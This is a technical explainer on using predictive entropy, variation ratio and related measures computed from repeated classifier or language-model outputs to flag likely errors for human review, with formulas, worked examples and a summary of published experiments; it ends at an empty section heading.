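# Flagging likely classifier errors with predictive entropy and variation ratio estimated from sampled outputs

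## What predictive entropy and variation ratio measure

Predictive entropy and variation ratio measure how much a classifier's answers vary when it runs many times on the same input. Variation ratio is the share of answers that differ from the most common answer. Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the classifier's distribution over labels, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more labels. A classifier that gives varying answers for an input is often wrong about it, so a high score on either measure is a reason to have a person check the input before anyone acts on the answer.

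A classifier assigns each *item*, meaning one input such as a scan or a sentence, to one of $K$ classes. Neural-network classifiers usually also return a probability vector, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each class. These $K$ numbers add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the largest number. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) gives a breast-cancer example in which the system declines to answer and calls in a doctor when its uncertainty exceeds some level. That decision may depend only on how uncertain the system is, not on which diagnosis it favours, so a single measure of uncertainty can replace the whole vector. To *flag* a prediction is to treat it as doubtful because that measure exceeds a threshold.

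A language model used as a classifier returns text from which the user reads a label, but no ready-made measure of uncertainty for the complete answer. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) estimates this uncertainty by asking the model the same question many times and measuring how much the replies vary. This method requires no access to the model's internals and works through any provider's interface.

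### Where the variation comes from

A trained network with fixed weights always produces the same output vector for the same item. The entropy of that vector reflects only one setting of the weights, and doesn't measure how much the answer would change under another setting that fits the training data just as well. Measuring that change requires adding randomness to the runs.

In neural networks, the easiest source of randomness to use is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in *Monte Carlo dropout* they leave it on and run the item through the network $N$ times. Each run switches off a new random selection of units, called a mask, so the item passes through a slightly different network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani,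 2015) shows that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, which works with a distribution over plausible weights instead of the single set that ordinary training produces. Under this interpretation, each mask is a draw from that distribution.

An *ensemble* gets its variation from several networks trained separately for the same task, for instance from different random starting weights. Each network contributes one answer. Bhatt and colleagues rank ensembles of deep networks among the best-performing ways to quantify uncertainty, but also among the most computationally demanding, because the user has to train and run every network.

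Language models need no such additions, because they ordinarily generate text by random sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while at temperature 0 the same input is expected to produce the same output (*ALARM*, 2025). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports how often this randomness changes the label. It defines "instability" as the proportion of 100 randomly sampled texts that receive more than one label over ten runs at temperature 1.0, which is the share of texts with a variation ratio above zero.

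Each answer from one random run is a *sampled output*. The formulas below work on any collection of answers, not only sampled outputs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes entropies over 64 differently prompted predictions for the same text, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) takes the entropy of votes from a panel of different language models. The meaning of the result depends on where the answers come from. Disagreement between prompts, for example, shows sensitivity to wording, which a model may have even if it answers each prompt the same way every time.

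### The two measures

Let $p_k$ be the probability that a run gives label $k$. The variation ratio is

$$\mathrm{VR} = 1 - \max_k p_k .$$

The variation ratio is 0 when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $1 - 1/K$, when all $K$ labels are equally likely. That maximum is 0.5 for two classes and about 0.67 for three. It is always below 1 because the most common label has a share above zero.

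Predictive entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k ,$$

where a label with probability 0 contributes nothing. The quantity $-\ln p_k$ measures how surprising label $k$ would be: zero for a certainty, large for a rarity. Entropy is the average surprise over runs. It ranges from 0 to $\ln K$, which is 0.69 for two classes, 1.10 for three and 2.30 for ten. With the natural logarithm the unit is the *nat*. Some authors take logarithms to base 2 and report bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

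Nobody knows the $p_k$ exactly, so in practice one puts the observed shares in their place. Say a classifier with classes A, B and C runs ten times on one item and returns A seven times, B twice and C once. The *modal label*, the one that turns up most often, is A. The variation ratio is $1 - 7/10 = 0.3$. The entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats.}$$

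An estimate that uses only the labels from the runs is a *counted estimate*. If the runs return probability vectors, one can also average the vectors and apply the same formulas to the mean, which gives an *averaged estimate*.

Here is the example among some other ways in which ten outputs can fall.

| Ten outputs | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 A | 0 | 0 |
| 7 A, 3 B | 0.3 | 0.61 |
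| 7 A, 2 B, 1 C | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 6 A, 4 B | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 4 A, 3 B, 3 C | 0.6 | 1.09 |

The second and third rows have the same variation ratio because it depends only on the modal label's share. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) lists the same limitation for a rescaled form of the measure, which does not change with how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Entropy also depends on that division, so the two measures can rank items in opposite orders. The item with 6 A and 4 B is more uncertain by variation ratio, but less uncertain by entropy, than the item with 7 A, 2 B and 1 C. This cannot happen with only two classes, because the two measures then rise and fall together.

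Neither measure shows whether the spread comes from uncertainty within each run or disagreement between runs. Suppose a network with two classes returns the vector (0.5, 0.5) on every run, and another returns (1, 0) on half of its runs and (0, 1) on the rest. The average vector is (0.5, 0.5) for both networks, so the entropy estimated from it is 0.69 nats for both. A third measure, mutual information, distinguishes them by subtracting the average entropy of the single runs from this estimate. It is 0 for the first network and 0.69 nats for the second.

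Papers use the name "variation ratio" for different formulas, so it helps to check the formula before comparing published figures. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* multiplies the variation ratio by $K/(K-1)$ so that it runs from 0 to 1 for any number of classes, which gives the ten outputs above a score of 0.45. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, define a variant that measures how often the sampled outputs disagree with the label from the ordinary run without dropout. If that run had returned B, the score would be 0.8. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name for a formula that averages the similarity of every pair of answers and subtracts the result from 1. If similarity means an exact match, the same ten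 outputs score 0.51. Below, "variation ratio" always means one minus the share of the modal label.

For free-text answers, where different sentences can mean the same thing, *semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and then takes the entropy over the groups.

### Origins

The variation ratio comes from survey statistics. Freeman (1965), in *Elementary applied statistics*, a textbook for students of behavioral science, presented it as a measure of how poorly the mode, the most common category, summarizes a set of data. Claude Shannon had introduced his entropy in 1948 for the engineering of communication channels. *Indices of Qualitative Variation* (Wilcox, 1967) covers both measures. It was written for analysts of public opinion on defense policy, whose survey answers fell into categories with no natural order. Wilcox explains entropy, measured in bits, as roughly the average number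 of yes-or-no questions needed to guess the right category.

Yarin Gal applied both measures to neural networks in 2016, replacing survey respondents with random runs of one network. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still refers readers to that work for the precise definitions. In *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (2020), Mena, Pujol and Vitrià used both measures to reject doubtful predictions from a sentiment classifier that they treated as a black box. They trained a second network to estimate how much the classifier's probability vector should vary on each text, drew random vectors based on that estimate, and withheld the predictions with the most spread.

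### True value, estimate and correctness

Freeman asked whether the mode describes the data well. That is a different question from whether the mode is correct, but the two are easy to confuse when the data are a classifier's outputs.

Suppose the classifier in the example would answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% over unlimited runs. For this item, the *true value* of the variation ratio is then 0.4, and the true value of the entropy is 0.90 nats. The ten outputs that split 7, 2 and 1 gave estimates of 0.3 and 0.80. Another ten might split 5, 4 and 1 and give 0.5 and 0.94. These estimates are called *plug-in estimates* because they use the observed frequencies in the formula as if they were the true probabilities. An estimate tends to get closer to the true value with more outputs. With few outputs, it is also too low on average, an error statisticians call *bias*.

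The "true" value describes only the classifier at its current settings, so raising the temperature or the dropout rate will usually change it even though the item is the same. The true value also does not determine which label is correct. If the item belongs to class A, the prediction A is right even with a variation ratio of 0.4. A classifier that answers A on every run for an item of class B has a true variation ratio of exactly 0 but is wrong every time, and further runs would not reveal the error. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* gives the same caution about its own entropy-based score for labels, which measures disagreement and does not establish that a label or a prediction is incorrect.

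When nine of ten sampled outputs match, they are good evidence of what the model will output next time, but much weaker evidence of the correct label than nine matching labels from separate readers would be. The runs may well be independent draws from the model, but any misinterpretation of the item by the model affects them all. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated labels from language models and found them strongly correlated within items under every model and prompt it tested.

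Whether a high score goes with errors depends on the task and has to be tested by experiment. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) tested an entropy-based score on question answering and found that it picked out likely errors much better on questions that needed little or no reasoning.

### AUROC and calibration

Testing how well an uncertainty score flags errors requires items with known correct labels. The usual summary measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting one half.

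AUROC measures how well a score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. For example, a classifier gets two of five items wrong, with variation ratios of 0.5 and 0.3, and three right, with variation ratios of 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Pairing each wrong prediction with each right one makes six pairs. A pair earns 1 point if the wrong prediction has the higher variation ratio and half a point if they tie. The wrong prediction at 0.5 is above all three right ones, which gives 3 points. The one at 0.3 is above 0, tied with 0.3 and below 0.4, which gives 1.5 points. The AUROC is therefore $4.5/6 = 0.75$. An AUROC of 1 would mean that every wrong prediction scores above every right one, and a score unrelated to errors would average 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so converting entropy from nats to bits doesn't change the AUROC.

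A classifier is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often its labels are correct. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are right. Without calibration, a variation ratio of 0.3 cannot be read as a 30% chance of error. Calibration does not guarantee a useful warning score either. Bhatt and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the overall class frequencies for every item, which is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about any particular item. A score computed from those frequencies is the same for every item, so every pair ties and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

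## Choosing what to sample and which measure to compute

An uncertainty score depends on what changes between runs and on whether the user counts labels or averages probabilities. Each of these often matters more than the choice between entropy and variation ratio.

### What to vary

Dropout changes a network's weights but stays close to the one solution that training reached, while an ensemble contains several such solutions. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on four datasets of small images, with ten sampled networks for each method. The individual dropout networks were less accurate than the intact network, and averaging their outputs only restored accuracy to about the intact network's level. Averaging an ensemble's outputs gave higher accuracy than its individual members had on all four datasets.

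A dropout score is also a poor indicator of how hard the task is. Zhang and colleagues ran dropout on images that their networks had classified correctly. For a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, about 30% of the dropout runs disagreed with the ordinary prediction. For a network with 88% accuracy on photographs of animals and vehicles, only about 5% did. A disagreement rate of 30% is normal for the first network but unusual for the second, so a threshold set for one does not suit the other.

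Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, gave an early account of where dropout sampling fails. They compressed images of handwritten digits to points on a plane, turned points from all over the plane back into images, and ran a dropout network on the results. They found "holes" far from the training data, where the network classified meaningless images with high confidence even with dropout on. They attributed the holes to dropout exploring only the area around one solution. Some of the holes closed when they pooled the runs of several dropout networks with different random starting weights. They judged this by eye from plots, and they warned that an ensemble may also miss some plausible solutions.

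A language model's weights stay fixed when text is sampled from it, so repeated answers reflect the spread of one model's output distribution. They cannot show whether another model that fits the training data equally well would answer differently.

For a label of one token, temperature changes the distribution in a known way. If the model gives label $k$ probability $p_k$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability is

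$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/T}} .$$

An item with label probabilities (0.8, 0.2) at temperature 1 has a variation ratio of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50 nats. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become (0.94, 0.06) and the measures fall to 0.06 and 0.22, while at temperature 2 the probabilities become (0.67, 0.33) and the measures rise to 0.33 and 0.64. Changing the temperature doesn't change how items rank when there are two classes, but it can when there are three. For example, an item with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a variation ratio of 0.5 at every temperature, but one with (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) at temperature 1 has a ratio of 0.55 there and 0.43 at temperature 0.5. These calculations no longer apply when a model writes several sentences before the label, because temperature affects every token.

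In *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, Santos (2026) had the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct label 3,728 test sentences as hateful or not. Agreement among repeated labels fell as Santos raised the temperature. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. When the model received the sentences one at a time, repeat runs agreed on only 98.2% of the labels. Sending the sentences in batches of 32 removed this variation. A small variation ratio at temperature 0 may therefore come from the computing set-up rather than the item.

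Santos also varied the prompt. At temperature 1, the modal label had an average share of 97.1% without a definition of hate speech, 95.4% with a definition from Bulgarian law, and 96.7% with Reddit's rule on hate. The mean variation ratios were therefore 0.029, 0.046 and 0.033. Each ratio describes the spread under a single wording. Measuring how often the label changes between wordings requires pooling runs from several prompts.

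The prompts should then be paraphrases of one question, because a model that gives different labels under two different definitions may be applying both correctly. For example, Reddit's rule protects people on grounds of gender and disability, while the first of the two Bulgarian articles covers only race, nationality and ethnic origin.

### Counting labels or averaging probabilities

Suppose five runs of a network all return the vector (0.6, 0.4). The most likely label is A every time, so the variation ratio and the entropy of the counted labels are both 0. The mean vector is also (0.6, 0.4), so the averaged variation ratio is 0.4 and the averaged entropy is 0.67 nats. Counting the most likely labels measures only disagreement between runs, so it misses uncertainty that is present in every run.

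If the runs had instead drawn their labels at random from (0.6, 0.4), as a language model does, the variation ratio would settle near 0.4 as the number of runs grew. This holds in general. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability of label $k$ in run $i$. Drawing one label from each run's vector produces label $k$ with an average frequency of

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik},$$

which is the mean vector again. Drawn labels and averaged vectors therefore have the same true value, although their bias differs when $N$ is small. Counts of most likely labels have a different true value, and more runs do not close the gap. A paper that reports a "variation ratio" from dropout usually means the count of most likely labels, while one that samples a language model means drawn labels.

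When the probabilities are known, drawing labels from them only adds noise. Santos ran the model once per sentence, stored its logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), and drew 50 labels from the resulting distribution, which was already known exactly. With two classes, ranking the sentences by the entropy of that distribution and by the expected share of the modal label would give exactly opposite orders, a rank correlation of −1. Santos reports correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Ties probably account for much of the difference, because when agreement averages 97%, many sentences get 50 identical labels even though their probabilities differ.

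One pass is enough only if the model writes the label first. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before the label, and the label's probability depends on that reasoning. One run may end with probability 0.99 on A and the next with 0.99 on B, so the user still needs several runs and can average the label probabilities across them.

Many providers do not return these probabilities. Those that do usually supply the logarithm of each token's probability, a "logprob". According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature, so its users can only count labels at whatever temperature OpenAI has set. The November 17 entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not specify whether that model supports either.

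For other models the evidence is mostly posts on user forums, which is weaker than documentation. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted logprobs as a confidence signal for labels got them from OpenAI's models with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after requiring answers in a fixed format. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that logprobs are not available for reasoning models. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin learned that Gemini did not yet return logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface. That exchange is undated and does not cover Google's own interface. Sending a trial request with the exact model and output format is a faster way to check than reading old posts. People who run an open model themselves, as Santos in effect did on rented machines, can always read the logits.

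The changelog also shows that OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind the name "chat-latest", most recently on November 24, so runs collected under that name over several days may come from two different classifiers.

### Entropy or variation ratio

With two classes the measures rise and fall together, so the choice makes no difference to the ranking. If $v$ is the variation ratio, then the entropy of the same distribution is

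$$H = -v \ln v - (1-v)\ln(1-v),$$

so each threshold on one measure has an equivalent on the other, and both have the same AUROC. Flagging every item with a variation ratio above 0.3 flags the same items as an entropy threshold of 0.61 nats.

The sentiment experiments of Mena and colleagues seem to contradict this. Although there were only two classes, positive and negative reviews, entropy picked out errors better than variation ratio in all four pairings of training data and target data. But Mena and colleagues took the entropy of the averaged random vectors and based the variation ratio on the most likely label of each vector, so the two scores came from different distributions. Their result is evidence for averaging the vectors rather than counting their labels, and doesn't help in choosing between the two formulas.

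They also report that this averaged entropy beat the plain entropy of the classifier's original output. That claim is harder to accept, because their method draws random vectors whose expected value is the original output, so the two entropies coincide with enough draws. Any real advantage would have to come from using a limited number of draws.

With three classes the order can reverse, and two items with known probabilities help to decide which order is better for finding errors:

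| Probabilities | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.95 |

If the probabilities were calibrated for each item, variation ratio would be the right score for finding errors because it would equal the chance that the prediction is wrong, which is 50% for the first item and 40% for the second. The spread over two other labels raises the second item's entropy and may matter to a reviewer choosing among the alternatives, but it doesn't make the prediction more likely to be wrong. Real probabilities are seldom calibrated this well, so the spread may carry some extra information about errors, but only a test on labelled items can show whether it does.

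### Mutual information

Mutual information isolates the disagreement between runs. With $p_i$ for the vector from run $i$, the formula is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i).$$

The table below compares it with the other measures on four invented sets of ten runs. The first numeric column counts each run's most likely label.

| Vectors from ten runs | Counted variation ratio | Averaged variation ratio | Averaged entropy | Mutual information |
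|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) ten times | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) ten times | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.49) five times, (0.49, 0.51) five times | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| (0.99, 0.01) seven times, (0.01, 0.99) three times | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

In the third row, the runs return almost the same vector, but tiny differences change the most likely label from run to run. The counted variation ratio therefore reaches its maximum, while mutual information stays close to zero. The runs differ substantially only in the last row.

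Smith and Gal compared entropy and mutual information on images halfway between two digits. They made these from 3,000 pairs in two ways. Blending the compressed versions gave plausible but ambiguous digits, while blending the pixels gave images unlike anything in the training data. Entropy was high for both kinds, but mutual information separated them.

This separation can make errors harder to catch. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is easy to misclassify, but its mutual information is low because every run divides the probability between the two in about the same way. Mutual information is a better guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. It also cannot exceed the predictive entropy, so an item with low predictive entropy has low mutual information too.

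Smith and Gal's main experiment used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, ran each picture 20 times with dropout, and tested whether each measure separated attacked pictures from ordinary and noisy ones. Against one iterative attack, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 and averaged entropy only 0.07. Entropy scored so far below 0.5 because the attack had raised the wrong label's probability, so attacked pictures nearly always had lower entropy than the others. Against a simpler one-step attack, mutual information reached only 0.56, and 0.50 when they counted only the attacks that had changed the label. Zhang and colleagues found no advantage for mutual information in their own adversarial tests, where its AUROC was always within 0.03 of entropy's.

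The same formula works for prompts. Suppose one wording gives the labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and a paraphrase gives (0.3, 0.7). The mean is (0.6, 0.4), with an entropy of 0.67 nats. The two wordings have entropies of 0.33 and 0.61, which average 0.47. This average is the variation that would occur under a fixed prompt, and the remaining 0.20 nats come from the change of wording.

### Disagreement with the deployed prediction

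The measures so far depend only on the sampled outputs, not on the prediction that the user will act on. That prediction often reflects the samples, for instance when the system returns the modal label. With dropout it may not, because many systems return the label from an ordinary run with dropout off and use the random runs only to compute the score.

Zhang and colleagues' variant of the variation ratio is the share of dropout runs that disagree with the deployed label. It suits cases where the deployed label comes from an ordinary run without dropout. In their example, the ordinary run is wrong and every dropout run is right, so the standard variation ratio is 0 and the variant is 1. The two measures are equal when the deployed label is also the most common label among the dropout runs.

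They tested the measures on four image networks and four attacks, with 50 dropout runs per digit image and 100 for each of the other images. The variant had a higher AUROC than the standard variation ratio in all sixteen combinations. The gain was largest for one network on small photographs, where the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.98, and close to zero in one test on large photographs. The standard variation ratio, which counts each run's most likely label, beat averaged entropy in all sixteen combinations. Mena and colleagues found the opposite for movie and product reviews, so neither result supports a general rule about whether counting or averaging works better.

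The errors in this test were unusually favourable to the variant because they came from attacks that change an image step by step and stop as soon as the label flips. This leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, where a little dropout noise easily flips the label back. A single ordinary run was enough to detect most of these errors, and the gap between its two largest probabilities had a higher AUROC than any dropout measure in all sixteen combinations. When Zhang and colleagues made errors by random mutation instead, the disagreement was much weaker, and on one network its mean fell from 0.87 for an attack to about 0.40. Natural mistakes need not lie near a boundary either.

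Users who have probability vectors can make a similar comparison without counting. Let $p^*_k$ be the deployed network's probability for label $k$. The cross-entropy

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p^*_k \ln \bar p_k$$

is large when the sampled runs give little probability to the labels that the deployed network favours. Suppose the deployed vector is (0.9, 0.1). If the runs average (0.6, 0.4), the cross-entropy is 0.55 nats, and if they average (0.4, 0.6), it is 0.88. The averaged entropy is 0.67 in both cases, although in the second the runs favour the other label.

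### How much the measure matters

Schweighofer and colleagues tested entropy, mutual information and a family of cross-entropies on natural mistakes, but did not test variation ratio. They ranked the test images by each measure, kept the most certain ones, and averaged the accuracy as the share kept rose from half to all. The figures below are for ensembles and are averaged over the four image collections. One column shows results when the system returns a single member's prediction, and the other when it returns the ensemble's average prediction.

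| Measure used for ranking | One network predicts (%) | Ensemble average predicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 79.67 | 83.02 |
| Entropy of one network's vector | 87.50 | 89.20 |
| Averaged entropy | 88.12 | 90.23 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 |
| Mean cross-entropy, predicting network against each member | 88.24 | 89.46 |
| Mean cross-entropy, ensemble average against each member | 88.22 | 90.30 |

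The best measure compared a single network with the others when that network made the predictions, and started from the ensemble's average when the average made them. Averaged entropy came within 0.12 percentage points of the best measure in both columns, and the figures varied by about 0.05 to 0.11 points between repetitions. Computing entropy from the whole ensemble instead of one network gained 0.6 points in the first column and 1.0 in the second. Averaged entropy is therefore a reasonable default for a user who already has an ensemble, since a more elaborate formula would add little.

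With dropout, the measures ranked differently. The best one for detecting mistakes was the cross-entropy in the formula above, between the intact network's vector and the average of the dropout runs. It came first whether the intact network or the average made the prediction, though only narrowly ahead of a closely related measure. Schweighofer and colleagues suspect that the dropout samples were poor on some of the image collections. Their result, which was for natural errors, agrees with Zhang and colleagues' in that both favour measures that use the network without dropout.

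The ranking of the measures changed again when the task was to detect images that came from a different collection. Averaged entropy was among the best measures for both ensembles and dropout. Mutual information did much worse overall, contrary to a common assumption that it suits unfamiliar inputs. With dropout, measures of disagreement still ranked first on two of the collection pairs. On one artificially corrupted collection, they were clearly better when the corruption was mild, but the advantage disappeared as the corruption increased.

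All these experiments used images and networks that return probability vectors, so they give little guidance on counted labels from a language model. A user with access to the vectors should store them for every run, along with the vector behind the deployed prediction, so that every measure described here can be computed without running the classifier again. The user can then choose between the measures by testing them on labelled items from the actual task. A user who has only the sampled labels can choose from variation ratio, counted entropy and the rate of disagreement with the deployed label.

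## Why disagreement goes with errors, and which errors it misses

The case for flagging items on which the outputs vary rests on calibration. Among all items for which a calibrated classifier outputs labels A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the correct label is A for 70%, B for 20% and C for 10%. The same match holds for every other distribution the classifier produces, so the correct label behaves like one more sampled output. In this example, two runs on the same item agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$, and a single run agrees with the correct label with the same probability. If a calibrated classifier's runs often disagree with each other, they must therefore disagree with the correct label equally often.

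### The best score for a calibrated classifier

For a calibrated classifier, the true variation ratio is the probability that the modal label is wrong. No other score computed from the same distribution can have a higher expected AUROC for detecting errors. AUROC compares two items only when one prediction is wrong and the other is right. If the two predictions are wrong with probabilities $e_1 > e_2$, only the first is wrong with probability $e_1(1-e_2)$, and only the second with probability $e_2(1-e_1)$. The first of these is larger by $e_1 - e_2$, so a score does better on average by ranking the first item higher. Variation ratio orders every pair this way. For any fixed number of flags, flagging the items with the highest variation ratios also catches the most errors on average.

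Entropy and variation ratio rank the distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in opposite orders. Variation ratio is higher for the first, and entropy is higher for the second. The probability that only the first item is misclassified is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the probability that only the second is misclassified is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. When exactly one item is misclassified, variation ratio is therefore higher for that item 60% of the time, and entropy 40%.

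This argument requires a stronger form of calibration than the usual tests check. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) compares confidence in the most frequent answer with how often that answer is correct, using bins. A classifier could pass such a test if it were wrong on 30% of the items with distribution (0.6, 0.4, 0) and on 50% of an equal number with distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because the average is the expected 40%. Entropy would then carry information about errors that variation ratio lacks. The argument also covers only scores computed from the classifier's own distribution, and a second model or a human reader may provide other information about the item.

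### What entropy says about the error rate

For a calibrated classifier, entropy limits the chance of error without fixing it. Write $e$ for the chance that the modal label is wrong. Fano's inequality states that

$$H \le h(e) + e\ln(K-1), \qquad h(e) = -e\ln e - (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

The term $h(e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the modal label is correct. The other term is the most uncertainty that can remain about which of the $K-1$ other labels is correct when the modal one is wrong. A large entropy is possible only if $e$ is large, so the inequality gives a lower limit on the error rate. The Hellman-Raviv bound gives an upper limit:

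$$e \le \frac{H}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72\,H \quad \text{(with } H \text{ in nats)}.$$

Suppose an item with three possible classes has an entropy of 0.80 nats. The chance that its modal label is wrong is at least 0.29 by Fano's inequality and at most 0.58 by the Hellman-Raviv bound. The upper bound is slightly loose here, because no three-class distribution with this entropy has a chance of error above about 0.51, but the range is still wide. The distributions (0.71, 0.145, 0.145) and (0.486, 0.486, 0.028) both have an entropy of 0.80 nats, and their modal labels are wrong 29% and 51% of the time.

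Both inequalities also hold for a whole set of items, with the mean entropy and the overall error rate in place of $H$ and $e$. This gives a rough check on calibration. For example, a classifier with a true mean entropy of 0.10 nats and an error rate above 7% can't be calibrated.

### When calibration fails

A poorly calibrated score can still rank items correctly by risk. For example, an overconfident classifier might be wrong on 10% of the items with a variation ratio of 0.02 and on 30% of those with a ratio of 0.10. The ratios badly understate the risk, but a user can still flag the riskier items by their higher ratios. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) cautions that the relative frequency of a model's sampled answers may not be a well-calibrated probability, and proposes fitting a correction on labelled data held out from training. A correction that always rises with the score makes the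 probability estimates more accurate but does not change the AUROC.

The problem is worse when two groups of items have the same label distribution but different error rates, because no formula applied to the sampled labels can tell the groups apart. This happens when a model repeats a wrong answer as consistently as right ones, when several labels are acceptable, and when people disagree about the correct label.

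### The same wrong answer every time

Language models' error rates are far above zero on items with zero entropy, although the Hellman-Raviv bound puts the chance of error on such items at zero. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, had two models answer factual questions repeatedly and grouped the answers by meaning. The table shows how often the models were wrong when all the answers to a question had the same meaning. The shares follow from the precision that Ma and colleagues report for semantic entropy, a measure that is always zero on these questions.

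| Model and questions | Wrong among unanimous answers | AUROC of semantic entropy, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 25% | 0.70 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 23% | 0.77 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, English | 14% | 0.75 |

Even a calibrated model would make some unanimous errors, because a few outputs can match by chance. An answer with a probability of 0.87 appears in all five outputs about half the time. But chance doesn't explain 44% well. A calibrated model would have to be close to evenly split on most of those questions, and an even split between two answers gives five matching outputs only one time in 16.

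In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test. They counted an error as "self-consistent" if 15 outputs sampled at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. The models date from 2024, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in current ones.

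Semantic entropy separated the varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and question set. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. The low score follows largely from the definition, because self-consistent errors have zero entropy and so can tie with a right answer but never rank above one. Methods that do not measure disagreement also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. The probability the model assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63. A small network trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.75 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same question set.

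A second model helps more. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations raised the trained network's AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and models trained on more similar data might share more mistakes.

A model can be confidently wrong even when it knows the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in one run at temperature 0 and in five sampled runs. They then put the same questions into a different setting, such as a message from a child working on a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each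 measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

These percentages apply only to errors on questions that the model could answer under the ordinary wording, so they don't measure how common such errors are overall. They show that sampling under a single prompt can miss an error that another prompt would reveal. Pooling runs from the ordinary and altered wordings would have exposed all of these errors, because Simhi and colleagues had selected questions that the model consistently answered correctly under the ordinary wording. Pooling runs from two altered settings is a weaker check, because some confident errors occurred in both. With semantic entropy as the measure, the errors common to both settings made up 7% to 27% of all confident errors in either, compared with 3% to 11% for random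 selections of errors.

Nobody has established why models repeat errors. Tan and colleagues suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they tested neither. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* interprets entropy mainly as a sign of missing knowledge, which fits its finding that entropy works best on questions that need little reasoning. Entropy would stay low if a model followed the same faulty reasoning in every run. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to fix the problem in training, which is not an option for someone who can only query a finished model. It rewards the model for correct answers and for agreement between outputs that tracks correctness.

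### Several acceptable answers

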